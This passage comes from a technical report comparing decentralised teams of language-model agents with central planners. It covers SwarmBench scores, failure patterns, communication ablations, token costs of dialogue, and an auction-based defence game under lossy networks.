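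| Flocking | Arrange themselves into a given shape, such as a hollow square | The greatest reduction so far in their distance from that shape |
| Transport | Push an obstacle out of the only exit, then leave the map | Each agent that leaves earns the fraction of the time still remaining |

The flocking task is really a formation task, since the agents don't have to travel together or match velocities. In the pursuit task, the prey can run along a row as fast as stationary agents can pass messages about it.

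Transport requires the closest cooperation. The obstacle weighs 5, and a push works only if its force at least equals the combined weight of the obstacle and the agents pushing it. Each agent weighs 1 and pushes with a force of 2, so *n* agents need 2*n* ≥ *n* + 5, which means at least five must push in the same direction in the same round. An agent cannot coordinate this by sending "push now", because the others would receive the message one round too late.

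### Scores of thirteen models

Ruan and colleagues tested thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025, with five runs of each task and no training or worked examples. Nine of the models had these average scores:

| Model | Pursuit | Synchronisation | Foraging | Flocking | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 0.52 |
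| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |

No model was best at everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far ahead at synchronisation, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

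Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero on transport, and each probably succeeded just once. Each model's standard deviation is exactly twice its average score, which is what five runs produce when four of them score zero. o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which are also reasoning models, scored zero. One success in five runs is too little evidence that either model had learned something the others had not.

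### Four ways the groups failed

Ruan and colleagues identified four patterns of failure, mainly by watching the runs. They did not count how often each occurred.

Some agents kept moving in one direction regardless of the task. For example, agents using Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted towards the bottom right of the map while the prey was elsewhere. An agent that can't see a target has little information with which to correct this bias, and copies of one model tend to share it, so the group searches the same part of the map.

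In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) measured a similar habit in a maze with three doors at every junction. Every agent received the doors in the same order. Teams that couldn't communicate did worse when the exit was behind the second door than behind the first, and much worse when it was behind the third, because the agents tended to start with the first door.

In a second pattern, which Ruan and colleagues call an information silo, some agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash formed a cluster and interacted with one another but shared nothing useful with the rest. The short message range makes this likely, because once a cluster is more than two cells from everyone else, its messages reach only its own members, who probably know the same things already. An agent has to leave the cluster to pass information on, but each one may have a good local reason to stay.

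Agents also crowded together, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet they blocked one another's way to the food or the nest. Because they all choose at the same time, several can head for the same gap, and late arrivals then block those trying to leave.

Finally, agents lost track of places they had visited. The prompt includes only the last five rounds of views, so an agent that spends longer than that away from the nest has no record of the nest's location. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash had to find it again. They could have avoided this by repeating the nest's coordinates in every message, because the prompt also lists an agent's own recent messages.

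Part of the difficulty comes from the limited view itself and would remain if an agent worked alone. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) tests a single agent with a five-by-five view on maps with shallow dead ends, which look like promising routes until the agent has gone in. SwarmBench would also need to test agents alone to separate this problem from poor coordination.

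### Wider views and larger groups

Ruan and colleagues also varied the view and the number of agents, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash. They replaced the irregular transport obstacle with a solid square, which is easier to push.

| Task | Wider view | More agents (8, 12 or 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Better at 5×5 than 3×3, little further gain at 7×7 | Best with 12 |
| Synchronisation | Same pattern | Opposite pattern to pursuit, with 12 the weakest |
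| Foraging | Same pattern | Worse as the group grows |
| Flocking | Same pattern | Little change |
| Transport | Slightly worse at 7×7 than 5×5 | Better with 16 than 8 |

The effects of group size mostly make sense. More agents can supply more force in transport, but they get in one another's way around the food and the nest. In pursuit, extra agents help surround the prey until they start obstructing each other.

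Ruan and colleagues suggest that the widest view may overload the model with irrelevant detail. This is plausible, but messages reach every agent within view, so a wider view also gives agents more messages to read, including some from further away. The test can't show whether the extra cells or the extra messages caused the dip in transport.

### What the message analyses measured

Two analyses of the SwarmBench messages seem to conflict. Messages strongly predicted an agent's next action in one analysis, but their content only weakly predicted the group's performance in the other.

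To analyse the agents' actions, Ruan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an agent's next action from its view and the messages it had just received. They then shuffled either the views or the messages among the examples and measured how much worse the predictions became. In several tasks, shuffling the messages worsened the predictions more than shuffling the views did.

This doesn't prove that the agents acted on the messages. Neighbours see much of the same area and run the same model, so they often reach the same decision independently. If one agent writes "moving up to push", its neighbour may move up too, even without reading the message. The method may also understate the importance of the views, because it converts both views and messages into numbers with a tool designed for sentences, which probably represents a grid of letters and dots less well than a message.

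To analyse group success, Ruan and colleagues calculated twelve features of each run and correlated them with the final score. Some described movement, such as how far the agents travelled and how often one successfully pushed another. Others described the messages, such as their length, the proportion of digits in them, and how similar they were in meaning. The researchers conclude that movement generally predicted success better than the messages did. In pursuit, however, the strongest single predictor was the proportion of digits in the messages, and in synchronisation it was the average message length.

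These features also don't measure whether a message was true or useful. "Prey at (3, 4)" and "prey at (4, 3)" contain the same digits, but one of them sends the group to the wrong place. Talking can help even when the correlation is weak, if struggling groups talk more because they need more help. A strong correlation can also appear without any benefit, since a more capable model may both write more coordinates and catch more prey. To find out whether talking helps, researchers have to run the task again without messages.

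### Switching the messages off

In *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, Turkcan (2026) trained small models on SwarmBench tasks. The models scored about the same with and without messages in pursuit, foraging and synchronisation. Even messages that told other agents where to move didn't help. Eight agents caught the prey 1.12 times per run with these messages and 1.16 times without them.

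Turkcan's explanation is that a message helps only if another agent can see something that the agent that has to act can't. Most of the SwarmBench runs used grids of eight-by-eight or ten-by-ten cells. A five-by-five view covers up to 39% of the smaller grid and 25% of the larger one, so agents often had little to report.

In a simulation of sixteen road junctions, by contrast, only the junction just beyond a blocked road could detect the blockage. Warning the other junctions reduced the average delay per person by about 24 seconds, from roughly 380 seconds, across ten scenarios. These scenarios were chosen in advance because warnings had helped conventional software in them.

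The SwarmBench result shows that these agents didn't depend on messages, but not that messages couldn't help, since a trained model may have learned to ignore them.

Jha and colleagues trained small models on tasks that gave them more to talk about. In one, each of four agents received a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted the complete list in order. No agent had a special role, and each decided for itself when to send or read messages. The researchers compared three ways of training them:

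- Agents that shared one reward for the team's success succeeded 93% of the time.
- Agents that imitated successful teams succeeded 35% of the time.
- Agents that earned a reward only for their own correct answers succeeded 13% of the time.

The last group failed because an agent's own number is useful only to its teammates. These agents learned to wait for the others' numbers, and many stopped sending their own. With a shared reward, most teams settled on having every agent broadcast its number once.

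Any agent could find the maze's exit alone, but success fell by 19 percentage points without messages. Agents that could communicate claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished, which cut repeated exploration by nearly half. They also succeeded about equally often whichever door led to the exit, so communication largely removed the harm from their shared habit.

The number task gets harder as the team grows. If each transfer of a number succeeds with probability *q*, an agent in a team of *n* receives all the others' numbers with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. At 95% per transfer, that is 86% for four agents and 46% for sixteen. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four and tested larger ones without retraining. Their method kept its advantage up to twelve agents, but every method performed poorly at sixteen.

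### One learned rule for every agent

Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, trained a single decision rule that every agent in a group uses, and tested it with 16, 32 and 64 agents on SwarmBench. The rule is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and each round works as follows:

1. Ordinary software turns the agent's view into a proposed move.
2. The model receives this proposal, the agent's current commitment (such as a belief about where the prey is), and short reports from neighbours. Each report has scores for how new it is, how much support it has, how far it conflicts with other evidence, and how long it will remain valid.
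3. The model chooses an action, and may also send a report or change its commitment.
4. The software checks the answer, blocks repeated reports, deletes expired ones and carries out the move.

The model learned by imitating GPT-4o's answers to 6,912 local situations. Zou and colleagues also trained it to make the same decision when they shuffled or renamed the neighbours, and to predict how the reports around it would change. After this extra training, it gave equivalent answers to renamed situations 95% of the time, up from 72% with imitation alone.

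The table gives the scores for 16, 32 and 64 agents. The hand-written rule uses similar short-lived reports but no trained model.

| Task | No messages | Hand-written rule | Waggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 1.71 / 1.30 / 7.00 | 1.80 / 2.20 / 6.19 | 1.90 / 2.64 / 8.23 |
| Synchronisation | 0.30 / 0.10 / 0 | 4.20 / 2.80 / 1.50 | 5.80 / 5.00 / 4.20 |
| Foraging | 1.31 / 0.89 / 2.86 | 0.84 / 1.16 / 2.33 | 1.55 / 1.64 / 4.33 |
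| Flocking | 5.40 / 5.00 / 4.30 | 7.60 / 7.20 / 6.50 | 7.80 / 8.10 / 7.70 |
| Transport | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.45 / 0.55 / 0.45 | 1.20 / 1.55 / 1.70 |

The SwarmBench part of the training covered only pursuit and foraging, so the other three rows show that the rule carried over to new tasks. Messages made the clearest difference in synchronisation. Large groups almost never matched their lights without messages, whereas Turkcan's agents, on small grids, did as well without them as with them. In pursuit with 64 agents, most of the score came simply from having many agents, since silent agents caught the prey seven times.

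When 64 agents exchanged ordinary messages without Waggle's system of commitments and lasting reports, they caught the prey only 0.99 times, which was worse than when they sent no messages.

Transport remains mostly unsolved. Each agent that leaves can earn almost a full point, so 64 agents could in principle earn nearly 64, but Waggle earned 1.70. Waggle's scores can't be ranked against those of the thirteen earlier models, because its agents had software that proposed their moves and the group sizes differed.

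### How much prompting alone can do

Zou and colleagues also changed only what made the decisions and kept the rest of the software the same. They scored groups of 64 agents on pursuit and foraging relative to a trained group of eight, whose score was set to 1. In a separate set of 40 tests, new evidence contradicted the group's agreed belief, for example because the prey had moved, and the agents had to agree on a new one.

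| Source of decisions | Pursuit and foraging | Groups that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 1.18 | 38 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained (Waggle) | 1.13 | 36 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 0.97 | 23 of 40 |
| Fixed rule in code | 0.90 | 14 of 40 |

With no messages, the score was 0.94, so prompting the small model to communicate added almost nothing to pursuit and foraging. But GPT-4o, with no training for the task, did slightly better than the trained model. Waggle is therefore evidence that training can bring a small model close to a larger one, but it doesn't rule out prompting. The software also matters. When Zou and colleagues removed the part that handles conflicting evidence, no group recovered.

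Very small models depend more on training. Turkcan's smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, initially scored zero in foraging, pursuit and transport. After learning from a program that planned for all the agents, it reached 55%, 48% and 26% of that program's scores respectively, and equalled the program at synchronisation. Training by trial and error improved flocking only modestly for two larger models, from 1.65 to 2.30 and from 0.80 to 0.95.

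Neither Turkcan nor Zou and colleagues tested the newest large models on SwarmBench. SwarmBench scores for newer models can be misleading, because *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a different benchmark with the same name. This second benchmark tests how well one model directs a team of sub-agents, which is close to the opposite of decentralised control.

The survival world of Tessera and colleagues is a better guide to newer models, since its agents also have local views and can broadcast messages. At the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only a prompt, earned 17.5% of the available reward for coordination, matching conventional learning agents trained for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 earned just 4.2%, despite coming second on ordinary tasks. Removing communication reduced coordination more than removing memory or reasoning did.

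The contents of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the rules of the basic game, and 8.8% when Tessera and colleagues added the rules for cooperating and pointed out which targets needed several agents. In *MASBench* (2026), agents on maps up to 18 cells wide did better with a memory, and best when they also chose whom to message and used a fixed message format. The fixed format made messages much shorter, probably because the agents no longer had to restate the background.

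## Success and cost compared with a central planner

In 2023, two research teams tested whether separate models that discuss a plan can do as well as one central planner. Both used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so their success rates are out of date. Their cost figures are still useful because the cost of a discussion depends mainly on how much text each model has to read.

### Dialogue against one planner in 2023

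Mandi and colleagues compared their dialogue method with a central planner on six tabletop tasks. The central planner received every robot's observations and abilities, and the same feedback on failed plans.

| Task | Success, dialogue | Success, central planner | Steps, dialogue | Steps, central planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort cubes | 93% | 70% | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Move a rope over a wall | 65% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
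| Sweep a floor | 95% | 100% | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Make a sandwich | 80% | 96% | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| Arrange a cabinet | 75% | 90% | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Pack groceries | 44% | 82% | 9.9 | 11.1 |

The step counts cover only successful runs. Mandi and colleagues report 20 runs per task, although a rate such as 93% can't come from exactly 20 runs. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference on the rope task, but not on the grocery task.

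Dialogue between agents did better than a central planner at sorting cubes. In this task, three robots stand beside a row of seven panels, and each can reach only three of them. Each robot has to get one cube onto a particular panel, and neighbours share only one panel, so they must pass cubes along. Mandi and colleagues observed that the talking agents worked out how to help one another, while the central planner made mistakes when it tried to satisfy every robot's limits at once. This may be because a model that speaks for one robot has to account only for that robot's reach.

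Packing groceries requires more geometry, because the model has to write a path of three-dimensional points for each arm. The central planner was better at correcting individual coordinates after a failed attempt.

The robots had different views in three of the six tasks, and the central planner did better than the talking agents in all three. It had an advantage in these tasks because it received every robot's view automatically, while the agents had to ask each other. On a real team, a central planner would also depend on what the robots reported.

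Chen and colleagues tested larger teams on four simulated tasks, with 40 runs of each. Teams of 4 to 32 robot arms passed boxes between the cells of a grid. In a harder version, boxes had to go through corners that held only one box at a time. In the other two tasks, teams of 4 to 10 robots carried boxes along warehouse paths or lifted boxes together without knowing their weight. The table gives the success rate, followed by the number of tokens relative to the central planner.

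| Task | Decentralised dialogue | Dialogue opened by a central plan | Central planner | Central plan checked by each robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass boxes between cells | 25%, 11.9× | 52.5%, 3.4× | 75%, 1× | 82.5%, 2.2× |
| Pass boxes through corners | 0% | 7.5%, 9.3× | 27.5%, 1× | 57.5%, 5.2× |
| Carry boxes in a warehouse | 0% | 5%, 14.0× | 15%, 1× | 62.5%, 9.2× |
| Lift boxes together | 52.5%, 50.3× | 67.5%, 24.5× | 90%, 1× | 100%, 21.5× |

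The decentralised dialogue was the least successful design in every task, and it used the most tokens in every task where it succeeded at all. The token counts understate its use because they exclude discussions that continued until they failed.

With few robots, the central planner did about as well as the checking hybrid, except in the warehouse, but it fell behind as teams grew. In a three-dimensional simulation with three or six arms, both designs succeeded in every run. The hybrid used 3.3 times as many tokens as the central planner with three arms and about 1.1 times as many with six. On tasks that one model can already plan, checking uses more tokens without improving the success rate.

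### What turn-taking costs

In a turn-taking discussion, each model reads the basic prompt and everything said so far. Suppose the basic prompt has *b* tokens, each message has *m* tokens, and the discussion lasts *T* turns. The model that speaks on turn *t* reads *b* + *m*(*t* − 1) tokens. Adding up all the turns gives:

tokens read = *Tb* + *mT*(*T* − 1)/2

The first term is the cost of rereading the basic prompt every turn. The second is the cost of rereading the messages, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

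For example, suppose ten robots each speak twice, with a basic prompt of 2,000 tokens and messages of 100 tokens each. Over the 20 turns, the models read 40,000 tokens of basic prompt and 19,000 tokens of earlier messages, and write 2,000 tokens. A central planner reads the 2,000-token prompt once and might write 300 tokens, 30 for each robot's action. The discussion therefore uses 61,000 tokens and the central planner 2,300, a ratio of about 27 to 1.

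If twenty robots each speak twice, the models read 158,000 tokens, even if the basic prompt stays the same length. From the 42nd turn onwards, rereading messages accounts for more than half of all tokens read so far.

Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. In the lifting task, the decentralised dialogue made 37 times as many calls as the central planner but used 50 times as many tokens, because calls get longer as a discussion goes on.

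Turn-taking also makes the robots wait longer. If each answer from a language model takes three seconds, 20 turns take a minute, while a central plan made in one answer takes three seconds.

Most of this token use and delay comes from the discussion, not from having separate models. If the ten robots each decided alone after reading the same prompt, they would read 20,000 tokens in total and could all answer at once. In the checking hybrid, the central model reads 2,000 tokens, and then ten models each read the prompt and the 300-token plan. If none of them objects, the total is 25,000 tokens, and the robots wait for only two answers, one after the other.

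*Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* reports a similar drawback in tests with two agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. One central model planned more efficiently because it considered both agents together, while separate models needed extra messages and replanning. The gap narrowed as the tasks became more complex.

### How discussions stall

In tests by Chen and colleagues, many decentralised dialogues were slow to reach a final plan. Models repeated earlier messages or kept proposing the same action. Each repetition made the next prompt longer and the useful information harder to find.

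Even in the checking hybrid, adding past dialogue to the past states and actions in the prompt reduced success at passing boxes through corners from 57.5% to 32.5%. Lifting boxes, however, required memory of past actions, because the models could see a box's size but not its weight and had to remember which combinations of robots had failed to lift it. Without any history, success at lifting fell from 100% to zero.

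Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *COHERENT*, found similar problems with teams of drones, robot dogs and robot arms. When the last speaker chose the next action after one round of discussion, the teams completed 24 of 40 tasks. They completed 15 when a second round was added so that the first speakers could respond to the others.

Some models treated a suggestion as if a robot had already carried it out. For example, the robot dog's model suggested putting an apple into a drone's basket, and the drone's model then suggested taking off, although the apple was not yet in the basket. The robots also had too little information about one another's abilities to judge what the others should do, and some discussions kept returning to the same points.

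Short context limits (the maximum text a model could process at once) made matters worse in 2023. The version of GPT-4 that Chen and colleagues used had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and a run failed if its discussion exceeded it. With a basic prompt of 3,500 tokens and messages of 100 tokens each, a discussion would reach the limit after 46 turns, so a team of 32 robots could not give every robot a second turn.

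Chen and colleagues don't report how many runs failed for this reason, so readers can't exclude these failures from the results. Token limits soon rose, and *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded Yet* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) notes that some models accepted 200,000 tokens by early 2024. With that limit, the same discussion could last almost 2,000 turns, although its cost would still grow with the square of its length.

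### What the early tests compared

In both 2023 comparisons, the models discussed a plan but one speaker wrote the actions for the whole team, so neither comparison tested agents that act independently. In Mandi and colleagues' system, a conventional motion planner then calculated the paths of all the arms together.

The models in the other comparison had no private information to share and, as Ullah and colleagues note, the robots faced no opponents. The low success rates therefore show that a long discussion was a poor way to write a joint plan, but they provide little evidence about agents that see different things and make their own decisions.

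The checking hybrid improved most on the central planner's success rate in the two tasks where robots could collide, the corners and the warehouse. A collision ended the run in these tasks, and the hybrid raised success by 30 and 47.5 percentage points. In the other two tasks, where collisions were not possible, it raised success by 7.5 and 10 points.

Part of this benefit may therefore have come from catching collisions. Chen and colleagues print a dialogue in which the robots' models do this. Their software checked only whether a plan had the right format and used available actions, so catching collisions was left to the models. Software can easily check whether two robots would occupy the same place. If the central planner had received that feedback, the hybrid's advantage might have been much smaller. This remains uncertain because the tasks with collisions were also harder in other ways.

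### How strong is the central planner?

A central language model can also plan poorly. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina had GPT-4 move all the agents on a grid to their goals, one step at a time. A program checked each step and reported any collisions to the model. They measured each success rate over five scenarios.

| Map | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 8 by 8 squares | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
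| Rooms, 32 by 32 squares | 100% | 80% | 20% | not reported |
| Maze, 32 by 32 squares | 0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Collisions caused only one of these failures. In 77% of the failures, the agents moved back and forth in one area, and in most of the others they took very long detours. One model chose every move here, so such oscillation does not always mean that separate agents are reacting to one another.

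The model was also poor at deciding which agent should wait. In one example, two agents were about to enter the same square. If one had waited one step, both would have arrived within five steps. The model moved them both away instead, and they took six.

Prompt length would be a problem for very large teams. At 250 tokens per agent per step, a prompt covering 50 steps for 1,000 agents would need 12.5 million tokens, although Chen, Koenig and Dilkina give the result as 5 million. A central planner can avoid much of this length by starting each step with a fresh prompt, since it needs only the current positions.

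The published version, *Solving Multi-Agent Path Finding as an LLM Benchmark* (2025), also reports success on an empty map and failure on the room and maze maps. These results still come from old models that chose moves directly.

A central model does better when it writes a program to search for a plan. *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (2025) tested this on robot arms that pass coloured boxes to matching bowls, with 20 runs per team size.

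| Team | Model answers directly | Model answers with ordinary code | Model writes code that searches and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real arms | 45% | 70% | 100% |
| Three simulated arms | 20% | 55% | 100% |
| Six simulated arms | 0% | 35% | 95% |

Direct answers did much worse here than in the similar simulation by Chen and colleagues, where the central model always succeeded, so the rates depend on the details of the test. Within this test, the improvement is still large. A decentralised design that beats a central model's first answer may not beat the best central planner available.

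### Designs between central and decentralised control

The main system in *COHERENT* combines a central model with a separate model for each robot. The central model gives one robot a subtask, such as picking up an apple. That robot's model chooses an action from a list or explains why the robot can't do the subtask, and the central model revises the plan. This system completed 39 of 40 tasks, compared with 25 for a central model alone and 24 for one round of dialogue.

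The central model and the dialogue differed by a single task, so Liu and colleagues' results don't show that either was better. They do show the value of feedback from the robots. Of the 15 tasks that required all three types of robot, the hybrid completed all of them, the dialogue ten and the central model eight.

Yu and colleagues later compared *COHERENT* with their own decentralised system, in which robots elect a leader but choose their own actions. Their system remained stable as they added robots and the prompts grew longer, while *COHERENT* got worse. In one run, the central model of *COHERENT* misjudged how much of the task was finished, and every robot stood idle. This kind of error can also happen in decentralised discussion, as in the earlier dialogue where Alice wrongly announced that the task was complete and her teammates stopped working.

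*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of decentralisation more systematically, comparing 15 settings on written reasoning tests rather than robot tasks. Every setting used the same open model and the same five agents.

At setting 0, a central controller handled the whole question. At setting 1, the question went to a decentralised network, in which each agent could answer it, split it or pass it on. At the settings in between, a coordinator divided the question into parts and randomly sent each part to the controller or the network. From just above 0 to 0.5, the parts were small, and each part's chance of going to the network rose from almost zero to 100%. Above 0.5, the parts were larger, and the chance started again from almost zero.

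| Test | Central (0) | Decentralised (1) | Best setting in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, after experience with BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, after experience with MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% |

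An intermediate setting was best in five of the six cases, but not always because it mixed the two kinds of control. The best setting for MMLU-Pro after experience with BBH was 0.5, which sent every part of the question to the decentralised network. The best settings for RBench-T and SMFR sent almost every part to the central controller. In these three cases, the best setting differed from the two extremes mainly in that a coordinator had divided the question first.

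Peng and colleagues also warn that their results don't show that mixing caused the gains. They suggest that dividing the question contributed, but they can't separate its effect from that of other changes in how the system processed and combined the answers.

### Wider tests with newer models

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs in 260 combinations of model, design and task. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and crafting objects in Minecraft. The newest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

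The design in which one model works alone is the closest match to this report's central planner. Kim and colleagues use "centralised" for a design in which a coordinating model directs several others.

| Design | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Separate models that exchange no messages | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised discussion | 47.7% | 26.1 |
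| Coordinator directing other models | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator, with messages among the other models | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, decentralised discussion was only slightly more successful than a single central planner, and it took 3.6 times as many turns. The central planner achieved 2.8 times as much success per token.

These averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% with one model to 60.9% with decentralised discussion and 63.1% with a coordinator. Different models could study company filings, news and operations separately, then combine their findings. In Minecraft crafting, success fell from 56.8% with one model to 33.2% with discussion and 28.2% with a coordinator. One model could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object, while a team wasted effort by assigning separate agents to look up the recipe and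 check materials that every agent could already see.

Robot tasks may follow the same pattern. Searching separate rooms resembles the financial task, because each robot can work alone and report back. Moving boxes through shared corners is more like crafting, because every move affects the next. This is only an analogy, since Kim and colleagues say they did not test physical robots.

They also found that extra agents tended to reduce success on tasks where a single model already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds more widely, discussion between agents will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve. The statistical model behind this threshold explains only a modest part of the variation in success, but it predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

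*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that the problem persisted with newer models. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios. Each agent served a different user, but all the users shared one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. For comparison, a single coordinating agent received every user's request.

The coordinator generally did better than the teams. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams sharing a queue for software changes achieved 81%, compared with the coordinator's 92%. In group bookings and food orders, the coordinator respected one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

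Several failures had little to do with users' conflicting goals. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In group orders, another agent nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But only 47–67% of runs had the request in that agent's prompt when it ordered, because agents could act before receiving their latest messages.

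Simple rules fixed some of these failures. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 respected the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The researchers report those instructions only for the teams, so the comparison with the coordinator is not quite fair.

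Paliskara and colleagues also found that a leader helped the teams sharing a computing budget. They told the leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to rank jobs by value. Teams with a leader beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen.

Robots on one team usually share a goal, so they should have less to disagree about than these agents. They may still compete for charging bays or narrow passages, and they can leave the work to others or act before reading a message.

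### How the hoped-for advantages hold up

Separate models can have shorter prompts, but discussion tends to lengthen them again. Yu and colleagues found that their decentralised system used less text per call than *COHERENT*, but it could make more calls, so it may not have used less text for the whole task. In Chen and colleagues' dialogues, every model received the full state of the environment as well as the discussion, so the prompts were longer than the central planner's.

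Working in parallel is an advantage only for agents that don't have to wait for one another, so taking turns removes it completely. The robots that each named a winner in a goal conflict kept this advantage because they all answered at once. The models in a checking hybrid also answer at once, so they keep it too.

None of these comparisons tested privacy, because the central planners received all the information and the discussing agents either had the same information or revealed what they knew.

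The best-supported benefit is that a robot's own model can report what that robot cannot do. This helped in sorting cubes and in *COHERENT*. But a robot can also send such a report to a central planner, so the benefit doesn't require decentralised control.

In the 2023 comparisons, neither research team switched off a model or a communication link during a run, so the results provide no evidence about how well either approach survives failures. Discussion between models may even be more fragile than central planning. Under the rules of Mandi and colleagues, every robot's model has to reply before any of them can propose a final plan, so one silent model could hold up all the robots.

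## Lost messages, false reports and short radio range

If a central planner breaks down or loses contact with the robots, they receive no new instructions, whereas robots that decide for themselves should be able to carry on. Ullah and colleagues tested part of this claim in their simulated defence game, where they could damage the radio network.

### The game, the teams and the faults

Four defenders guard a small region near one corner of an arena 100 units square. Two or four intruders start about 90 units away. The episode ends in a breach if an intruder enters the region within 40 simulated seconds. A defender that comes within 0.4 units of an intruder destroys it but is also removed from the game, so the team has no defender to spare against four intruders.

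Once per simulated second, each defender receives or chooses a task. It can pursue a particular intruder, hold one of four stations around the region, or scout one of 16 squares of the arena. In the main study, every agent on both sides used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost 2026 model. The three teams differed in how they divided the tasks:

- **Commander team:** One defender's model assigns a task to every defender, including its own.
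- **Auction team:** Each defender scores its possible tasks with a fixed formula, and its model adjusts the scores. The scores then serve as bids in an auction that ordinary software runs.
- **Independent team:** The defenders use the same formula and models, but each simply takes its own highest-scoring task.

Defenders exchange messages every tenth of a second, under one of five network conditions:

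- **Ideal network:** Every message arrives, one exchange later.
- **Independent loss:** Each link loses 30% of its exchanges at random.
- **Burst loss:** The average loss is also 30%, but the losses come in runs. A link alternates between a good state that loses nothing and a bad state that loses 90%.
- **False reports:** One defender, never the commander, reports an intruder 10 units south-west of its true position. The intruders approach from that side, so the false position usually makes the intruder look further from the region.
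- **Short range:** Messages travel at most 15 units, so defenders must relay them. The stations are 11 to 18 units apart.

Each team faced both numbers of intruders under all five conditions from the same 30 starting positions, which makes 900 episodes.

### How the auction works

The auction is much older than language models. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, presented it as a way for a fleet of vehicles to divide up tasks without a central planner:

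1. Each robot keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for every task, with the name of the bidder.
2. A robot without a task looks for tasks on which it can beat the highest bid on its list, and bids for the one it values most.
3. The robots send their lists to their neighbours. For each task, a robot keeps whichever bid is higher, and a fixed rule settles ties.
4. A robot that learns of a higher bid for its task gives way and returns to step 2.

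The auction is over when the lists stop changing. Suppose three robots value three tasks as follows:

| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| R2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| R3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

All three want X most, so they all start by bidding for it.

| Round | R1 | R2 | R3 | After the robots share their lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bids 9 for X | Bids 8 for X | Bids 7 for X | R1 has X, and the others give way |
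| 2 | Keeps X | Bids 5 for Y | Bids 4 for Y | R2 has Y, and R3 gives way |
| 3 | Keeps X | Keeps Y | Bids 3 for Z | R3 has Z |

Every robot now has its own task, and the total value of the assignment is 17. A central planner with the same numbers could have reached 19 by giving Y to R1 and X to R2. Choi and colleagues proved that the auction always ends without conflicts if the scoring meets reasonable assumptions, and they proved a limit on how poor the result can be.

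The auction works only if the robots receive one another's bids. If R3 is out of range, it never receives R1's bid of 9 and keeps X. R1 and R3 then both pursue X, a duplicate commitment, and no robot does Z. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) cites earlier studies that found both problems on unreliable networks, with a version of the auction in which robots bid for several tasks at once.

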